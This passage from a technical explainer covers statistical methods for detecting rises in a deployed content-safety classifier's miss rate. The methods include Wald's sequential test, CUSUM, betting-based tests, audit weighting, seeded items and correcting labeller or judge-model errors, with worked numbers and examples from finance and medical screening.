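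Casellina and colleagues then applied the binomial test to 45 EU banks' models for loans to small and medium-sized companies, using data from 2017 to 2024. Without a correction, the test flagged rating grades that held 16.7% of the banks' exposures. When it was corrected for assumed correlations of 5% to 10% and strong persistence, the figure fell to about 3%. Eight years of data were too few to estimate the correlation or the persistence, so the researchers took plausible values from earlier research. They present the uncorrected figure as a cautious upper bound and the corrected ones as more realistic.

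## Checking continuously without inflating false alarms

Each test so far is run once, on a sample whose size the operator chose in advance. An operator who runs a classifier every day will want to check it more often, but each check adds another chance of mistaking random variation for drift. If the operator tests a new, independent batch of harmful items each month at a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, for an unchanged classifier. With 250 items a month and a cutoff of six misses, the actual false alarm rate per test is 4.1%, and the chance over a year is still 40%.

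Retesting all the data collected so far inflates false alarms more slowly than testing each month's batch alone, because successive checks share most of their data. But an operator who keeps checking at the 5% level forever will still eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this inflation by simulating outcomes that had a 60% chance of being 1. They used the normal approximation to calculate a lower bound for that chance, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had the intended error rate when they calculated it once. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 outcomes, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

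The obvious fix is to divide the 5% false-alarm allowance among the checks. With twelve checks a year, each gets 0.42%, which raises the cutoff from six misses to eight. The chance of a false alarm during the year falls to 4.7%, but each check now detects a tripled miss rate only 48% of the time, down from 76%. If the checks have no planned end, the shares have to keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider one schedule in which the shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The twelfth check then gets 0.02%, signals only after eleven misses and detects a tripled rate 13% of the time.

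### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence from item to item, with one limit on false alarms for the whole period. Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. It compares two fully specified hypotheses, here the validated miss rate of 1% and a rate of 3% that the operator wants to detect, and updates their likelihood ratio after every labelled item. A miss is three times as probable at 3% as at 1%, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A catch multiplies it by 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98. In natural logarithms, each miss adds 1.099 to a running total and each catch subtracts 0.0204.

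The test signals when the ratio reaches 20, which is a total of ln 20, or 2.996. The chance that an unchanged classifier *ever* gets there is at most 1 in 20, for a reason that the betting test below makes plain. (Wald's original also has a lower limit, at which the operator stops and accepts the validated level. Monitoring has no natural end, so this version omits it.)

With these numbers, three misses cause a signal only if they come within the first 17 items, four within the first 72 and five within the first 127. Each further miss extends the limit by about 55 items. At item 250, a signal requires eight misses, compared with six in a single planned test.

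If the miss rate is 3%, the total rises on average by 0.03 × 1.099 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or 0.0132 per item. Dividing the limit of 2.996 by this gives an estimated average of about 230 items before a signal. The true average is nearer 260, because the last miss usually takes the total some way past the limit. Half of all runs signal within 182 items, and about 63% within 250. The single planned test signals in 76% of runs at item 250, but it ends there, while Wald's test continues and will eventually signal.

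The test is much weaker against rises that the operator did not specify. Its total tends to grow only if the miss rate is above 1.82%. At 2%, the average gain is so small that a signal takes over 1,500 items. At 1.5%, the total tends to fall, so the test will probably never signal.

Podkopaev and Ramdas set Wald's test aside because it requires knowing the distribution of the data under both hypotheses. This is an obstacle for a loss that can take any value between 0 and 1, but not for misses and catches, because the miss rate determines their distribution.

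### Restarting at zero: the CUSUM

The longer a classifier has performed at its validated level, the longer Wald's test takes to detect a later rise in the failure rate, because the running total keeps falling during that time. After 1,000 items with ten misses, exactly the validated level, the total is −9.2. If the rate then triples, the total has to climb 12.2 to reach the limit, which takes about 930 items.

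The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

total after item t = max(0, total before item t + increment)

The CUSUM uses the same increments as Wald's test, adding 1.099 for a miss and −0.0204 for a catch. While the classifier is healthy, the running total is at or near zero most of the time, so it usually starts from there when the miss rate rises. The CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new Wald test at every item and taking the highest total among them.

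However, false alarms are now certain if monitoring goes on long enough, because the classifier gets another chance to cause one after every return to zero. The relevant measures are therefore the average run length, which is the expected number of items before a false alarm if nothing changes, and the detection delay, which is the expected number of items between a change and the signal. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes the trade-off between them: an operator who wants to detect real changes quickly has to tolerate occasional false alarms.

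With the limit at ln 20 (about 3), the CUSUM detects a tripled miss rate after about 180 items on average, starting from zero. If the miss rate hasn't changed, the average run length before a false alarm is about 2,600 items. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast labels arrive. An operator with 250 labelled items a year would have a false alarm about once a decade, while one who labels 1,000 a day would have one every two or three days. Raising the limit to 5 lengthens the average run to about 22,000 items and adds roughly 150 items to the detection delay.

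Any sequential test can become a change detector in the same way. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Gary Lorden's result that if the operator starts a new test at every item, each with a false alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1 ÷ δ. For δ = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 items before a false alarm. The guarantee can be very cautious, since the run length here is 2,600 items, but that larger figure depends on the binomial model.

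### Betting against the validated level

A betting test reaches the same place as Wald's by a route that needs fewer assumptions. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each labelled item that the classifier will miss it. With outcomes coded as in the hit sequence, 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each item multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (outcome − p0)

The number λ sets the size of the bet. It can be anything from 0 to 1 ÷ p0, which keeps wealth from going negative. The gambler can change λ from item to item, as long as each choice uses only past outcomes.

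If the chance of a miss is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ × (p − p0). This is exactly 1 when p is at the validated level, p0, and less than 1 when p is below it, so the gambler cannot expect to make money in either case, whatever the strategy.

Ville's inequality turns this into a test. If wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and never has an expected gain, the probability that it ever reaches 1 ÷ α is at most α. For example, if α is 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and this happens with probability q. The expected final wealth is then at least 20 × q. It is also at most 1, because the game has no expected gain, so q is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore check after every item, stop whenever the evidence seems sufficient, or extend the monitoring, and the false alarm probability stays within 5%.

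Wald's test is one particular bet. To match it, the gambler sets

λ = (p1 − p0) ÷ (p0 × (1 − p0)) = 0.02 ÷ 0.0099 = 2.02

A miss then multiplies wealth by 1 + 2.02 × 0.99, which is 3, and a catch multiplies it by 1 − 2.02 × 0.01, which is 0.97 ÷ 0.99. The wealth equals Wald's ratio after every item. This bet also makes wealth grow fastest when the true rate is 3%. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) derives the same optimal bet, up to a change of scale, for a bank's forecasts.

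For an unchanged classifier, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 with this bet is about 3.5%. This is below 5% because wealth that crosses 20 usually lands well above it.

### What the guarantee needs in place of independence

The argument requires only that the chance of a miss on the next item, given everything that has happened so far, is at most p0, so the items need not be independent. Oestmann and Dickhaus's proof has the same structure. Within that limit, the chance can change in response to past results, for example when an attacker changes tactics after each catch or an engineer lowers the threshold after each miss. The binomial formula is not exact in such cases, but the betting test's guarantee still holds.

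Clustered items can still cause too many false alarms. In the earlier example, the classifier catches or misses each of 50 groups of five near-identical items as a whole. Once it has missed the first copy in a group, the chance that it misses the second is 100% rather than 1%, so the condition fails even though the overall rate is still 1%. With λ = 2.02, one missed group multiplies wealth by 3⁵, or 243, which is usually enough on its own to trigger a signal. The false alarm rate would therefore be far above 5%.

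A better approach is to bet once per group and use the share of the group that the classifier misses as the outcome, since the multiplier works for any outcome between 0 and 1. A group that is missed entirely then triples wealth, as a single missed item would. As before, the test then measures misses per distinct attack. One kind of dependence remains, because attackers may return to a known bypass a month later. The chance of a miss given the past is then again far above 1%, and the test may signal although the long-run average has not moved. That signal is still useful to an operator who wants to know about active bypasses.

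### Choosing the size of the bet

A large bet increases wealth quickly if the rate has risen a lot, but reduces it quickly while the classifier is healthy. A bet of λ = 1.01, which corresponds to Wald's test of 1% against 2%, doubles wealth after a miss and reduces it by 1% after a catch. The next table gives the approximate number of items each bet needs, which is ln 20 divided by the average gain in log wealth.

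| True miss rate | λ = 1.01 | λ = 2.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 7,500 | probably never signals |
| 2% | about 770 | about 1,520 |
| 3% | about 270 | about 230 |

The smaller bet needs only about 46 more items to detect a failure rate of 3% and half as many to detect one of 2%, so it is the safer choice for an operator who does not know how large a rise to expect.

The gambler can also split the starting wealth equally between the two bets and never move money between them. The combined bet is still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. The total wealth reaches 20 by the time either bet has multiplied its half by 40, whereas a single bet would have to multiply the full stake by 20. At a failure rate of 3%, this extra factor of two delays the alarm by at most about 53 items compared with the best single bet. Alternatively, the gambler can keep estimating the current failure rate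 from past outcomes and adjust λ to match.

### Confidence sequences and a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas use betting to estimate the miss rate as well as to test it. For every possible rate m, a hypothetical gambler bets that the true rate is higher than m. The operator discards m once that gambler's wealth reaches 1 ÷ δ, and the lowest remaining candidate is a lower bound for the true rate. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the operator ever discards the true rate is at most δ, so the bounds after every item all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. A series of bounds with this property is called a confidence sequence.

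Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares this lower bound with the upper bound on the original rate plus the tolerance. The test works for any loss with a known maximum, and the operator can process labels late or in batches. The sample used to estimate the original rate must consist of independent items from one distribution. The assumption about later items depends on the bound. The version with adaptive bets requires them all to have the same average loss. To allow for drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use an empirical-Bernstein bound, which adjusts to the variance in the data and covers the running average.

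The fixed bets above, which never change λ, keep their guarantee even when the miss probability varies from item to item, provided that its running average stays at or below p0 after every item. Under that condition, the product of the expected multipliers is at most 1, because ln(1 + x) is never more than x.

The simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* used the two overlapping clouds of points described earlier, with the same tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimated the original error rate of 12.7% from 1,000 points, which gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points higher. They then tried 20 different mixes of the two classes, drew up to 2,000 new points in batches of 50, and repeated each case 250 times. Tests with bounds that adapt to the variance detected harmful shifts more often and with fewer points than the test with Hoeffding's bound, and the test with the betting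 bound did best.

Because the baseline is uncertain, the test will usually miss a range of harmful shifts, and their formulas give its limits. A shift counts as harmful once the error rate passes 17.7%, which happens when the second class reaches about 44% of the points. But the test can reliably signal only once the error rate passes the upper bound plus the tolerance, about 20.2%, which happens when that class reaches 53%.

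In another experiment, the share of the second class rose from 25% to 85%, growing by ten percentage points after every 200 data points. Of the bounds compared, only the empirical-Bernstein bound was valid here. Its test consistently detected the rise, although a running average reacts late to such a drift. A third experiment used photographs with three levels of artificial fog and a model that outputs a set of possible labels. The operator tolerated a fall of five percentage points in how often the set contained the right label. Only the densest fog consistently caused a signal.

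Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for any change at all is also a betting test, but its gambler bets against the claim that all items come from one unchanging distribution. When the harmful mix was present from the first item, the gambler's wealth did not grow, because the data were consistently bad and so did not change. Even when 100 items from the original mix came first, the test detected a fall in accuracy of more than ten percentage points in only a small fraction of the 50 runs. Testing whether a classifier is worse than promised requires betting against the claim that it performs as promised.

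When the operator has no promised level to test against, Shekhar and Ramdas construct two confidence sequences, one running forwards from the first item and one running backwards from the latest. If the rate has changed, the two eventually settle on different values, and the test signals a change when they no longer overlap. With error probability α for each sequence, the average run length is at least 1 ÷ (2α). No method of this kind can detect a change in the first few items, because it first needs enough items to estimate the original rate.

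### E-backtesting in finance

Banks' supervisors have the same reason to want continuous checks, and researchers in finance have adapted betting tests to them. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, designed a test of expected shortfall, the average loss on a bank's worst days, which has replaced VaR as the standard measure of market risk in the Basel rules. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, like the multiplier in a fair bet. For expected shortfall at level p, such as 97.5%, it is

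e = (loss beyond VaR) ÷ [(1 − p) × (expected shortfall − VaR)]

On a day with no loss beyond VaR, e is zero. The gambler stakes a share s of the current wealth, so wealth changes each day by a factor of 1 − s + s × e. The betting test for misses has the same form, with e = outcome ÷ p0 and s = λ × p0. Ruodu Wang, one of the three designers, argues that the idea applies beyond banking, to any forecast for which a suitable e-value exists.

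Expected shortfall depends on the size of losses beyond the forecast, which a count of exceptions ignores. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, point out that these losses can become larger without becoming more frequent, and that a betting test on exceptions then has little power. Likewise, a classifier's misses may shift from mild insults to credible threats while the miss rate stays at 1%. An operator who can score severity between 0 and 1 could run the betting test on the average severity that gets through instead of on the miss rate.

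The original e-backtest assumes that the bank's VaR forecast is correct. Wang and Yu remove this assumption by considering every VaR, and every set of parameters in a standard time-series model, that could fit, and then reporting the lowest resulting wealth. This caution lowered the detection rate in their simulations. They ran 1,000 simulations of 500 days each, in which the bank's reports were 10% too low and the test signalled at a wealth of 10. In the most general model with normally distributed shocks, using the same bets on the same data, the detection rate was 53.8% when the test used the true VaR and parameters, 34.9% when only the parameters were known, and 27.7% when neither was known.

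In one comparison on real data, the cautious test was faster than the original e-backtest. Wang and Yu applied it to daily losses on the NASDAQ index from 2005, with forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks. Its wealth reached 10 on trading day 363, compared with days 480 to 714 for three versions of the original. But this is a single series, and the tests chose their bets differently and started from different histories, so we can infer little from the result about how much robustness delays detection.

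Oestmann and Dickhaus calculated how much data an e-backtest needs. Their simplest case, in which a loss either occurs or does not, is equivalent to the betting test for misses. If the true rate is 1% and the promised rate is 0.5%, the test needs 3,123 observations to have an 80% chance of ending with wealth of at least 20. The single planned test needs about 1,800 to detect the same doubling. The true difference is smaller, because the 3,123 figure counts only wealth at the end, while the betting test also signals if wealth reaches 20 earlier and then falls back.

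To reduce such delays, Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend lower thresholds suggested by the statistician Glenn Shafer, such as 3.5 for a 5% test. When they simulated correct forecasts over at most 1,000 observations, wealth reached 3.5 in less than 4% of runs. These thresholds do not work for a fixed bet on misses. With λ = 2.02, two misses within the first 48 items are enough to bring wealth to 3.5, and wealth will eventually reach that level about 19% of the time even if the classifier has not changed. Oestmann and Dickhaus instead set the bet size from past data and start with small bets, which helps explain the difference.

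They also simulated a case similar to the frozen classifier, in which a bank's forecasts never changed and were right on average while the true risk rose and fell. For the most skewed distribution of losses, the test with a 99% expected shortfall did not reach 70% power within 6,000 days. The usual bets depend on the whole history, so they do not increase when risk is temporarily high. For other models that misjudged changes over time, tests with bets based on only the last 50 observations detected the problem substantially more often.

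### One stream, several tests

The tests are easiest to compare on the same data. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of the first 1,000 harmful items, at items 50, 150 and so on. The miss rate then triples to 3%, with misses at items 1,033, 1,067, 1,100 and so on. The misses are evenly spaced to remove luck from the comparison, so the delays below are typical values and not averages. The second column uses a stream with a 3% miss rate from the first item.

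| Test | Delay if the rate is 3% from the start | Delay if it triples after 1,000 items | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test of each batch of 250, cutoff six | 200 | 200 | 40% in twelve batches |
| Exact test of each batch of 250, cutoff eight | 500 | 500 | 4.7% in twelve batches |
| CUSUM, limit ln 20 | 200 | 200 | One per 2,600 items or so |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 333 | 333 | One per 22,000 items or so |
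| Wald's test, or betting with λ = 2.02 | 233 | 933 | 3.5% ever |
| Betting with λ = 1.01 | 300 | 567 | At most 5% ever |
| Empirical-Bernstein bound against a fixed 1% | About 630 | About 815 | At most 5% ever |
| The same bound, with 1% estimated from 10 misses in 1,000 | About 1,980 | About 3,330 | At most 5% ever |

The last two rows understate how long the real test would take, because they are based on the best setting for the bound, which the operator could know only in hindsight.

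When the failure rate is high from the start, Wald's test needs only 33 more items than the uncorrected batches, and its limit on false alarms holds however long it runs. It does worse when the rate rises late. In that case, the smaller bet needs 366 fewer items because it loses less before the change. The CUSUM is the fastest reliable option after a late change, but it has no lifetime limit on false alarms.

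The empirical-Bernstein bound is slower because it does not use the fact that every outcome is either 0 or 1. Its guarantee also holds for other bounded losses. For misses, a fixed bet already covers the same running average, so waiting about 400 more items for the bound adds little. Most of the delay in the last row comes from the estimated baseline, which replaces 1% with an upper bound of 1.83%. Adding a tolerance of half a percentage point to that baseline would raise the delay from 1,980 items to about 5,500, even if the rate were 3% from the start.

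An operator who labels 250 harmful items a year needs eleven months to label 233 items and eight years to label 1,980. A fixed limit that the operator can defend without referring to the approval sample therefore helps more than any refinement of the test.

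## Misses that nobody has labelled

Every test so far needs a trusted label for each harmful item, including the ones the classifier passed. Those labels are scarce because misses are a tiny fraction of what a classifier passes. On the earlier platform with a million items a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a 1% miss rate means that about one in every 100,000 passed items is a miss. A reviewer who picks passed items at random has to read about a million of them to find ten misses. At 30 seconds an item, that takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. To find the 905 harmful items that the exact binomial test needs to detect a doubling, reviewers would have to read about 905,000 items of ordinary traffic.

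### Reviewing only blocked items

Blocked items are much easier to review. There are far fewer of them, a large share are harmful, and some senders appeal. But a blocked item cannot be a miss, so an operator who reviews nothing else always gets

miss rate = 0 ÷ (0 + true positives) = 0

however many harmful items got through. Medical researchers call the general problem verification bias: the result of a test influences who gets the more reliable check, which distorts the test's measured accuracy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

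Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 cancers out of 55, or 9%. But the biopsies covered three quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. A correction that Begg and Greenes proposed scales each group up to its full size. For a classifier, it reads:

estimated misses = passed items × (misses found ÷ passed items audited)

estimated true positives = blocked items × (harmful items found ÷ blocked items audited)

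In the screening example, this gives 50 missed cancers and about 67 detected ones, so the corrected miss rate is 43%.

The correction assumes that only the test result affects which items get checked. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for up to three screening tests, which would suit an operator who runs several classifiers on the same traffic. User reports violate the assumption, because people report harmful items far more often than harmless ones. An operator who treated reported items as a random sample of passed items would greatly overestimate the number of misses. It is safer to review every reported item, count each miss once, and scale up only the misses found in a random sample of the unreported items.

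The bigger problem is that a single miss can change the corrected miss rate substantially. In the screening example, finding one missed cancer instead of two lowers the rate from 23% to 13%, and finding none lowers it to zero. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a study of a cervical cancer test, in which 122 of 435 women had the follow-up examination. The study reported a corrected miss rate of zero, but finding one missed case would have raised it to 30%.

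The platform would have the same trouble. Suppose its classifier blocks 2,000 items a day, 990 of them harmful, and passes 998,000, 10 of them harmful, so the true miss rate is 1%. If the operator audits a random 10,000 of the passed items, about nine audits in ten will find no misses, and the operator will estimate the miss rate at zero. If an audit finds one miss, the operator will scale it up to about 100 and estimate the rate at 9%, so no audit of this size can give the correct rate.

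Confidence intervals do not fully solve this. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which about 10% had the reliable check. The test's true AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.75. After correction, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 when every patient had the check. Confidence intervals calculated by resampling were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 77% of the time.

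### Weighted audits

An operator can find more misses for the same effort by auditing suspicious items more often. The estimate stays unbiased if the operator knows each item's probability of selection, πᵢ, and divides by it:

estimated misses = Σ (1 ÷ πᵢ), over the misses that the audit finds

A miss enters the audit with probability πᵢ and then counts as 1 ÷ πᵢ, so on average it counts as exactly one.

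The obvious place to look for misses is just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the platform's 998,000 passed items scored close to it, and eight of the day's ten misses are among them. The table compares four ways to divide 10,000 audits.

| Audits near the threshold | Audits of other passed items | Misses found, on average | Average estimate of the day's misses | Standard deviation of the estimate |
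|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.1 | 10 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,675 | 8,325 | 1.4 | 10 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 | 0 |

The first row is roughly a simple random sample. An even split finds 40 times as many misses but reduces the standard deviation by only about a third, because each low-scoring miss it finds still counts as 198. The best split for this purpose puts five of every six audits on items far from the threshold. It is as precise as a random sample about 3.6 times as large, but its standard deviation for a single day is still larger than the number of misses being estimated. Auditing only near the threshold gives a perfectly steady estimate, but it leaves out every low-scoring miss, so it would not change if attackers found a wording that scores close to zero.

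Many real misses score low. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained small models to recognise the wrong verdicts of three safety classifiers on two datasets. Models that used only the classifier's score recovered 3% to 70% of the harmful items it had missed. Models that used its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict, recovered 29% to 81%, and did better for every combination of classifier and dataset. Activations, or a second classifier's scores, may therefore be a better guide than the classifier's own score for choosing which items to audit. A poor guide makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as every item the classifier passed has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

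Weighted counts do not follow the binomial distribution, so the exact test no longer applies. A betting test can use weighted outcomes if they have a known maximum, but with a maximum of 198 the bets must be very small, which delays the signal.

### Seeded items

An operator can also deliberately add harmful items to the traffic and count how many the classifier passes. The operator already knows these seeded items are harmful, so nobody has to search for them. However rare real harm is, the operator can add the 905 items needed to detect a doubling. The exact binomial test applies directly if the operator draws the seeded items independently from a large collection.

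Seeds measure the miss rate only for the kinds of harm the operator thought to include. Suppose the classifier still misses 1% of the familiar kinds, but a new kind now makes up a tenth of harmful traffic and the classifier misses 20% of it. The true miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, while the miss rate on the seeds is still 1%. Seeds can't represent an attack the operator has never seen, slang that is newer than the seeds, or a change in the mix of harms. They are better at detecting changes in the classifier and the software around it. If the seeds stay the same and their miss rate rises, something in the system must have changed.

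A faulty seed can be counted as a miss. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked GPT-4o to paraphrase harmful prompts. In a sample Leong checked by hand, 14% to 20% of the results were refusals instead of paraphrases. In another collection, the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which left only harmless padding in 200 of 300 supposedly harmful items. If 14% of an operator's seeds were refusals like these, even a perfect classifier would have a measured miss rate of at least 14%, because it would correctly pass them. Someone should therefore check the seeds exactly as the classifier receives them.

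### Late labels

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) notes that many applications get true labels only after a long delay, or never. Any delay adds directly to the time before a test can signal. If the miss rate triples, the platform passes 20 extra harmful items a day, which adds up to 1,200 during a 60-day wait for labels.

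Delay also biases the measured miss rate downward if misses take longer to confirm than catches. Reviewers may confirm a blocked item within a day, while a miss comes to light only when a victim complains. Suppose 40% of misses surface within a week. At the validated miss rate of 1%, the operator would have found only 4 of a day's 10 misses a week later, and would measure a rate of about 0.4%. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the operator would have found 8 of 20 and would measure about 0.8%, which is still below the validated rate.

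The operator can correct this by waiting until nearly all labels for a day's traffic have arrived, which delays detection, or by dividing the number of misses so far by the share that normally surfaces by then. Eight misses divided by 0.4 gives the correct 20. But that share comes from older traffic, so if users start to report harm faster, the corrected rate will rise even though the classifier has not changed. Audits avoid this bias if the labellers take equally long over every item.

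### Errors by the labeller

Misses are so rare that a labeller who is right 99% of the time can record far more false misses than real ones. Suppose a classifier catches 990 harmful items and passes a million items, ten of which are harmful. If a labeller reads the passed items, recognises all ten misses and wrongly calls 1% of the harmless items harmful, the labels will contain about 10,000 false misses and ten real ones. The measured miss rate will be 91% instead of 1%.

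If f is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly calls harmful, s the share of real misses that the labeller recognises, and N the number of passed items, then

apparent misses = s × misses + f × (N − misses)

Solving for the number of misses gives

misses = (apparent misses − f × N) ÷ (s − f)

This correction is exact on average, but it requires knowing f far more precisely than anyone is likely to. If the operator believes that f is 1% and it is really 1.01%, the correction is off by about 100 misses, ten times the true number. Reviewing every apparent miss a second time helps more. If the second labeller makes independent errors at the same rate, about 100 false misses remain, and a third review leaves about one. However, labellers tend to find the same items confusing, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

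Even a sample of mostly harmful items is sensitive to these errors. Suppose the labeller marked 5 harmless items as harmful among the 250 in the running example, and the classifier correctly passed them. They count as five misses, so one real miss is enough to reach the cutoff of six. The false alarm rate of the exact test rises from 4.1% to 91%.

A labeller can also make the opposite error and overlook real misses. If the true rate is 1% and the labeller overlooks 30% of the misses, the measured rate is 0.7%. This is likely when the labeller is an AI model with training similar to the classifier's, because both may fail to recognise the same harms. If the operator then switches to a labeller that overlooks none, the measured rate rises from 0.7% to 1%, which looks like drift even though the classifier hasn't changed. Having the new labeller relabel the old sample would show that the rise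 came from the change of labeller.

Operators often use different labellers for blocked and passed items, such as experts for blocked items and a cheap model for passed ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the medical version differential verification bias, and warns that using a superior check for positive results and a different one for negative results makes a test look better than it is. It cites a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had a normal or nearly normal result. Only 57 of them had the reliable X-ray examination, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later.

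Language models now do much of this labelling, and their error rates are high compared with a 1% miss rate. Sandoval and Topcu used OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano to judge whether prompts and responses were harmful. It agreed with the human labels on 91.9% of one dataset and 93.0% of the other. The choice of labeller also affected whether a change to a classifier counted as an improvement. When they corrected the verdicts of a classifier called WildGuard on the second dataset, its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.5% by GPT-5-Nano's labels but fell from 98.7% to 95.7% by the human ones. The human labels probably overstated the uncorrected classifier's accuracy, since its training data included many of the same items. Still, the correction had partly trained the system to match GPT-5-Nano's judgements.

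### Correcting a judge model with a few labels

An operator can use a judge model's cheap labels without trusting them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a judge's labels for many items with true labels for a few. Let U be the error rate that the judge reports for the classifier on items without true labels. On the items with true labels, let J be the rate that the judge reports and L the true one. The estimate is

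estimated error rate = L + η × (U − J)

The number η sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose the judge reports an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled items and 7% on the labelled ones, and the true rate on the labelled items is 5%. With η = 1, the estimate is 5% + 8% − 7%, or 6%. The labelled items show that the judge overstates the error rate by about two percentage points.

The estimate is unbiased for any judge, because U and J have the same expected value. A bad judge only adds noise, and the method sets η from past data to keep the noise low. The method requires the labelled and unlabelled items in each period to be independent draws from the same traffic. An operator who labels only blocked items violates this requirement, and no judge can correct for it. To raise an alarm, the method applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to the estimates, so the limit on false alarms also holds under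 continuous checking.

The experiments used one labelled and fifteen unlabelled items per step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its running error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method signalled at about step 760, and the same test with only the true labels signalled at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels never signalled during the experiment. In the second, a language model received questions it could not answer from step 200, and its running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method signalled at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. With η chosen from past data, using GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of a small open model moved the average alarm from step 509 to step 450.

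Saving 30 or 40 labels out of several hundred is useful but modest. The experiments tracked the average error over all items, and errors were common, so the gain could be smaller for a screening classifier. In unsorted traffic where one item in 100,000 is a miss, labelling one random item per step would find a miss about once in 100,000 steps. The labels would quickly show that a judge calls too many harmless items harmful, but they would hardly ever reveal a kind of harm that the judge and the classifier both overlook. The method is better suited to a sample in which harmful items are common.

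### Estimating errors without labels

Methods that use no new labels have to assume that something learned from old labels still holds. The simplest relies on the classifier's own scores. If these are calibrated, then of all items with a score of 0.2, 20% are harmful. Adding up the scores of the passed items then gives the expected number of misses, and adding up all scores gives the expected number of harmful items:

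estimated miss rate = sum of scores of passed items ÷ sum of all scores

Kivimäki and colleagues analyse the version for accuracy, which averages the classifier's confidence in its verdicts. They prove that the estimate is unbiased if confidence remains calibrated on the new traffic, and in many of their experiments its error grew in proportion to the calibration error. Their experiments cover changes in which items arrive, but not in what an item means. If an innocent word becomes code for a drug, the same text is more likely to be harmful, and previously calibrated scores become too low. Rare harm also requires extremely accurate scores. The platform's passed items should have an average score of 0.00001, and an average of 0.00002 would double the estimated number of misses.

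Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Its predictions are poor, so they use them only to separate items with likely high errors from those with likely low errors. On labelled data, they choose a cutoff that catches as many high errors as possible while keeping the share of items above it that have low errors under 20%. In deployment, the test tracks the share of all items above the cutoff and signals when a confidence sequence shows that this share has risen too far.

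The guarantee against false alarms requires that low-error items above the line not make up a larger share of traffic than they did in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues checked this condition and found that it held in only about half of their cases. In the rest, the excess was often below one percentage point. That is small for the models they studied, but in the running example a rise of one percentage point would double the validated rate.

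In their main experiment, Amoukou and colleagues withheld part of the training data for four prediction tasks and then gradually reintroduced it. The test detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that used the predicted errors directly, without the dividing line, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Natural changes were harder to detect. When the team trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from one US state at a time and applied them to other states and later years, the test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this test is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the classifier is still working well.

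### Monitoring a classifier's activations

Sandoval and Topcu also monitor drift with the small models from their audit results, which they call probes. Each probe is a logistic regression that estimates the probability that the classifier's verdict is correct. They use one probe for passed items and another for blocked items, because errors on passed items are misses and errors on blocked items are false positives. Training the probes takes labelled examples, but monitoring needs no further labels.

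For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts the items whose estimated chance of being correct is below 95% and, separately, those below 50%. It adds up log-likelihood ratios for each count, as a CUSUM does, starting from the rates in 2,000 items of clean traffic. Sandoval and Topcu set the alarm limits by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm over the next 19,000 items would be at most 30%.

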